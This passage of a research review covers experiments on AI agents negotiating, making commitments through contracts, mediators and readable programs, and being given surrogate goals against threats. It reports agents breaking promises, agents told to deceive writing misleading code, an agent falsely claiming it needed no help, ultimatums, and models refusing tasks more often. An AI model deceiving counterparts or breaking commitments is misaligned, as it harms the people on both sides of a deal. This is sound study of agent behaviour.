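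The first price either side mentioned predicted the final price much better than how much the agents cared about price did. Cosentino and colleagues tried to encourage real trades by making agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's preferences, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the agreements more efficient. The agents could write down a sensible exchange, but they didn't coordinate it with the offers before and after it.

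An agent that gives things away when it learns what the other side wants would probably be bad at making threats too, because a successful threat depends on knowing what the other side would hate to lose and demanding something in return. Cosentino and colleagues did not test this, since their agents could harm each other only by refusing a deal.

### A market for real belongings

The researchers invented the preferences in all these experiments, but in *Project Deal*, the market in which 69 employees' agents made 186 deals, the goods and their owners were real. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods based only on the deals made in one of the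 all-Opus markets.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One Opus agent sold a laboratory-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same stone for $35. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic cautions that the price differences may exaggerate Opus's bargaining skill, because Opus agents might have found better trading partners.

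The employees hardly noticed the difference, since they couldn't see the better price that another agent would have negotiated. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

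Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold or how much a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but Anthropic attributes almost all of this to their higher asking prices. Toughness may still have helped, since asking for more is one way of being tough, and the first price had a strong influence in the car negotiations. The aggressive sellers may also have had better things to sell.

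Anthropic reports no threats or binding commitments in the market. The agents partly met the conditions for one kind of commitment, because they had price limits from their owners and could not ask for new instructions. Schelling's board of directors gains from such an arrangement by making sure the seller knows about it. The agent that wanted to buy the folding bicycle did the reverse by announcing at the start that it had up to $100 to spend.

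### The model, the prompt and the setting

Models given the same instructions behaved differently in both Payne's crises and Liang and Xu's negotiations, so some of the variation must come from the models. But a model's behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, gave way to opponents in crises without a deadline, yet as a seller it held out longer than GPT-5-mini and got more. It may have held back in Payne's game because it was reluctant to use force rather than because it was generally willing to give way.

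Prompts had large effects when they changed what the agents had to gain or lose. In Liang and Xu's first set of negotiations, the patience figures in the prompt explained far more of the variation in the buyer's share of the profit than the models' capability or who made the first offer, though all the factors in the comparison together explained only about 15% of it.

The evidence on telling an agent how to behave is less consistent. Instructions had little effect in *Project Deal*, but Liang and Xu cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, whose organisers found that the entrants' prompting strategies mattered a great deal. The entrants were trying to win, whereas Anthropic's employees, one of whom asked Claude to bargain like a cowboy down on his luck, spent less than ten minutes telling it what they wanted.

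Threats were probably common in one study and absent from another because the settings differed. Payne asked for a statement of resolve on every turn and rewarded escalation. In the employees' market, an agent whose offer was refused could trade with someone else and had nothing obvious to threaten. Neither study shows how often agents would threaten each other if they could choose between threatening and proposing a fair deal.

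OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these experiments. Payne used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, which was already dated when he published his results, so his ranking partly compares models of different ages. Liang and Xu expect the exact shares and rankings in their study to change as companies update their models. They are more confident in patterns that appeared across roughly three generations of models, such as slow agreement and differences between companies. The money-losing contracts came almost entirely from the oldest models, so newer agents may rarely make that mistake.

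## Experiments that give AI agents ways to commit

The leaders in Payne's crises and the traders in Liang and Xu's negotiations could say anything, but nothing held them to it. Other researchers have given language models ways to make binding commitments, such as enforceable contracts, and measured the effects.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several devices in four games like the prisoner's dilemma. They told six models to maximise their own points. Without any device, the recent models almost always refused to cooperate.

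In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It publishes a plan and then chooses actions for anyone who delegates to it. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player, so the other gains nothing by staying out.

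The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The researchers' software then enforced the winning proposal. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means that everybody defects and 100% that everybody cooperates:

| Device | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| **None** | 7% |
| **New partners, with a long record of who did what to whom** | 23% |
| **New partners, with only each partner's own record** | 32% |
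| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 70% |
| **Contract** | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and the longer record can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which one the models will reach. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) compares commitment mechanisms in bank runs, debt rollovers and crowdfunding, and their effectiveness also varies across these settings.

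All six models earned more on average with contracts than with no device, so their principals would have had a reason to accept the contracts. One version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114% of what universal cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, which Tewolde and colleagues attribute to Claude sometimes being too nice. Full cooperation gives every player the same payoff in these games, so players have little to disagree about, and the games test whether agents can enforce an agreement more than whether they can choose one.

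### Contracts that agents negotiate

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) designed CT-Bench, a game with more to bargain over. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 16-square board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up one chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips, one of which is needed to enter the green goal square. Players score 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if they reach the goal, and nothing otherwise.

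On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can reach the goal alone, and on another 20, neither can. On the remaining 40, Red can reach it alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. The prompts tell both players to be selfish.

In the main version, a player can promise to pay for the other player's later moves in return for a similar promise, but it can refuse when the time comes. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of these promises on average.

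Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before anybody moved. They tried three kinds:

- **A list of squares.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. Another language model, the judge, writes the agreement as a structured list, and both players must accept it. The software then transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has none left to give scores zero.
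- **A plain-language contract.** The players make the same kind of agreement, but the only record is their conversation. The judge rereads it before each move to decide whether the contract covers that move.
- **A points contract.** Each player agrees to give the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal. The software transfers the points at the end, but players can still break promises to pay for squares.

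| | Share of the highest possible joint score | Both players reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 77% | 60% |
| **List of squares** | 89% | 79% |
| **Plain-language contract** | 75% | 57% |
| **Points contract** | 78% | 62% |

Only the list made a clear difference, and it helped mainly because the players otherwise had to trust each other. In another version of the game, where they could swap chips on the spot, the list raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%.

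### Who gained from the contracts

Each model played against a copy of itself. The models differed greatly in how often they broke promises and in how much the list of squares helped them:

| | Promises broken without a contract | Joint score without a contract | Joint score with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 1% | 91% | 93% |
| **Llama Maverick** | 13% | 97% | 96% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 23% | 72% | 88% |
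| **Qwen-3-235B** | 39% | 66% | 90% |
| **Llama Scout** | 53% | 84% | 83% |
| **Qwen-3-30B** | 94% | 52% | 82% |

Haiku and Maverick had little room to improve. The two Qwen models and GPT-4.1 gained a lot, but Llama Scout gained nothing even though it broke half its promises.

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on the 20 boards where neither player can finish alone. When Qwen-3-30B went first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises and scored 51.5 points on average, while GPT-4.1 scored 3.2. With the list of squares, Qwen-3-30B could no longer break its promises, yet its average rose to 65.2, and GPT-4.1's rose to 48.5.

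The results were different when GPT-4.1 played Haiku. Haiku kept every promise, while GPT-4.1 broke about a quarter of its promises. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged about 70 points and Haiku about 62. The list reduced both averages to about 60, so neither principal would have had reason to want it. Each average comes from only 40 games, however, and Haiku's small loss may be due to chance.

On the boards where only Blue needed help, the list raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. Suppose both players have a route of six moves, and Blue is one red chip short. Without a deal, Red gets 70 points and Blue gets nothing. If each pays for one of the other's squares, both get 70, so Red has no reason to sign. If Blue pays for two of Red's squares in return for one, Red gets 75 and Blue gets 65, so both gain.

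The agents seldom found deals like this. In about half of the contracts on these boards, each player paid for the same number of squares. Only 6% of the boards ended with both players getting more than they could have alone, although this never happened without a contract.

Red bargained harder over points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for all 20 of Blue's points, settled for 18 and gave only its help in return. When Red issued an ultimatum in such negotiations, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Red often said that it would otherwise go on alone. This is a warning by Schelling's definition, because Red would want to go on alone anyway.

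Information about the other side also helped Red. When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's chips and best route, Red secured 12.9 more points than it gave away, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden. The sellers in the car negotiations gained nothing from learning what the buyer wanted, perhaps because a buyer's taste in car interiors is harder to exploit than Blue's dependence on Red.

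### Gaps in the contracts

Many of the contracts in Wyse and colleagues' study were incomplete, though the study did not test whether agents would look for loopholes. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, each needed two chips from the other. The contracts covered only about 2.6 squares per game instead of the necessary 4, so the players had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises.

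Agents with a list of squares proposed an average of three such arrangements per game, compared with 1.4 for agents with a plain-language contract. Both agents reached the goal in 46% of games with a plain-language contract and 61% without any contract. When agents with a plain-language contract declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with a list. An incomplete contract can be worse than none if the parties think it covers everything. A list may make the missing squares easier to notice.

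On some boards, both squares next to the goal had the same colour, so the player with chips of that colour could secure its own route and then refuse to supply the chips for the other's last steps. Without a contract, players in this position broke 30% of their promises at those squares. The points contract reduced this to 21%, because it gave them a share in the other player's success.

An agent can also mislead the other side before signing. In one published negotiation, Blue claimed that it could reach the goal without help, which was impossible on that board. Red agreed that Blue didn't need help and added a green chip to its offer, although each agent's prompt included what the other needed.

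Enforcement was unusually good. Under plain-language contracts, the judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, though this figure excludes any moves it wrongly refused. Both players had a neutral judge that charged nothing and software that collected every payment. Principals in different countries, or with assets that a court could not reach, would have less reason to expect their agents' contracts to be enforced.

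### Programs that the other side can read

Players who can read each other's programs can, in theory, make conditional commitments without a court to enforce them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write such programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

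Each agent wrote a program to play the game for it, and the program could read the opponent's program as it played. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times for each pairing.

The software ran each program exactly as submitted, so an agent was committed to its program until it submitted the next version. The software also ensured that the code each program read was the code its opponent was running. Agents outside a laboratory would have to prove to each other that the code they show is the code they run. Since no agent could keep its program secret, the experiment doesn't show whether principals would agree to let other agents read their agents' programs.

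Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 wrote all the programs, so the experiment can only show what one model does under different instructions, not which models cooperate and which deceive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it helped.

The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's code, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. Yet they didn't score much more than their opponents. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the others.

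The programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first version and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In the Coin Game, they became more complicated. The agents continued to study each other's code between games, and about 90% of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program.

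Most of the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma therefore seems to have come from ordinary reciprocity, which is possible over ten rounds even when players can't read each other's code. A single round would have tested program equilibrium better, because players can't use tit-for-tat to punish defection in a one-round game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the types that scored well became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could persist, depending on the initial mix.

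Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% when every name was scrambled. Models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance. The strategies came from a public library whose contributors had no reason to hide what their code did, and a program written to deceive would probably be harder to read.

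Lin and colleagues proposed that agents write their strategies as readable code. They had a language model repeatedly revise its program to do as well as possible against the other agent's current one. The method worked in coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together, but agents in these settings have little reason to break a commitment. In Chicken, an agent using this method would swerve for any opponent whose program never swerves.

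### Teaching a model a surrogate goal

A principal can give an agent a surrogate goal without the other party's agreement, which a contract would require. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models such a goal by making them respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to spend the same amount on harming their principal.

GPT-4 generated 101 scenarios, which the researchers then filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for an entry in its online directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The agent can only give in or refuse.

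The models' original responses to threats were a poor starting point. Some models almost never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt that made the responses more varied and told the models to ignore pointless threats. This prompt partly determined the behaviour that the surrogate goal had to reproduce.

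They compared four methods:

- **A plain prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples, so that it learns to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **A three-step procedure** asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the rewritten version.
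- **The three-step procedure with fine-tuned translation** uses a model trained specifically for the rewriting.

The three steps take place in separate conversations. A model that knew the threatener would only burn money might refuse more often, because nobody it cares about would suffer. In the last step, the model sees only the ordinary threat, so it cannot treat the two cases differently.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step procedure, and the plain prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

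The comparison between fine-tuning and the three-step procedure is less certain than this ranking suggests. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5 and tested it on about 30 held-out scenarios. With the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, so they got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

### Side effects and small errors

To test whether the surrogate goal affected behaviour without a threat, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The three-step procedure changed the probability that a model would try to save the money by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The plain prompt changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. Fine-tuning changed it by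 about 9 points, so although it best matched the response to threats, it had more side effects than the three-step procedure.

The plain prompt also hurt some models' performance on unrelated tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mainly because it refused to answer more often, while the similarly capable GPT-4 was unaffected.

The main test treats errors in both directions alike, but they have different consequences. In the earlier example, Bob's agent gives in to Alice 75% of the time, and she expects to gain $125 whether she threatens to burn money or threatens him with hostile advertisements. If the agent instead gives in to threats to burn money 78% of the time, Bob's expected loss rises from $150 to $156, still far below the $275 he would lose without a surrogate goal. If it gives in to them only 72% of the time, Alice expects to gain $116 from them and will go back to threatening hostile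 advertisements, so an error of 3 points in that direction could defeat the purpose of the goal. The discount the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests for surrogate threats would leave some room for such errors.

### Would a threatener believe it?

Bob's own software enforces the surrogate goal, and Alice must believe it works. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this requirement but did not test it, because the threateners in their scenarios were characters in a text.

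The three-step procedure might be easier to verify than fine-tuning because Alice could read the instructions for each step, whereas fine-tuning changes parameters that she can't interpret. She would still need proof that Bob's agent was following the instructions. Schlegel and Sun describe protected processors that might provide this proof, and they cite measurements showing that running a language model on such hardware reduces performance by no more than 7%. Alice could then repeat the researchers' test on the verified system to see how often it gives in.

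Neither Bob nor Alice has a reason to object to a close match, but one may not be possible in real disputes, because an agent usually has more than two possible responses. Bob's agent might answer hostile advertisements with favourable ones, but there is no obvious equivalent when Alice burns money.

The models are also old. Oesterheld and colleagues published in April 2026 but fine-tuned their models in April 2024, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were among the most capable models they tested. Newer models may follow the plain prompt more closely, which would make the other methods less necessary.

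The opponents in the experiment could not change their behaviour after meeting an agent with a surrogate goal. A threatener that could adapt might ignore the surrogate goal, make threats more often or look for wording that the detection step misses. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future experiments measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.
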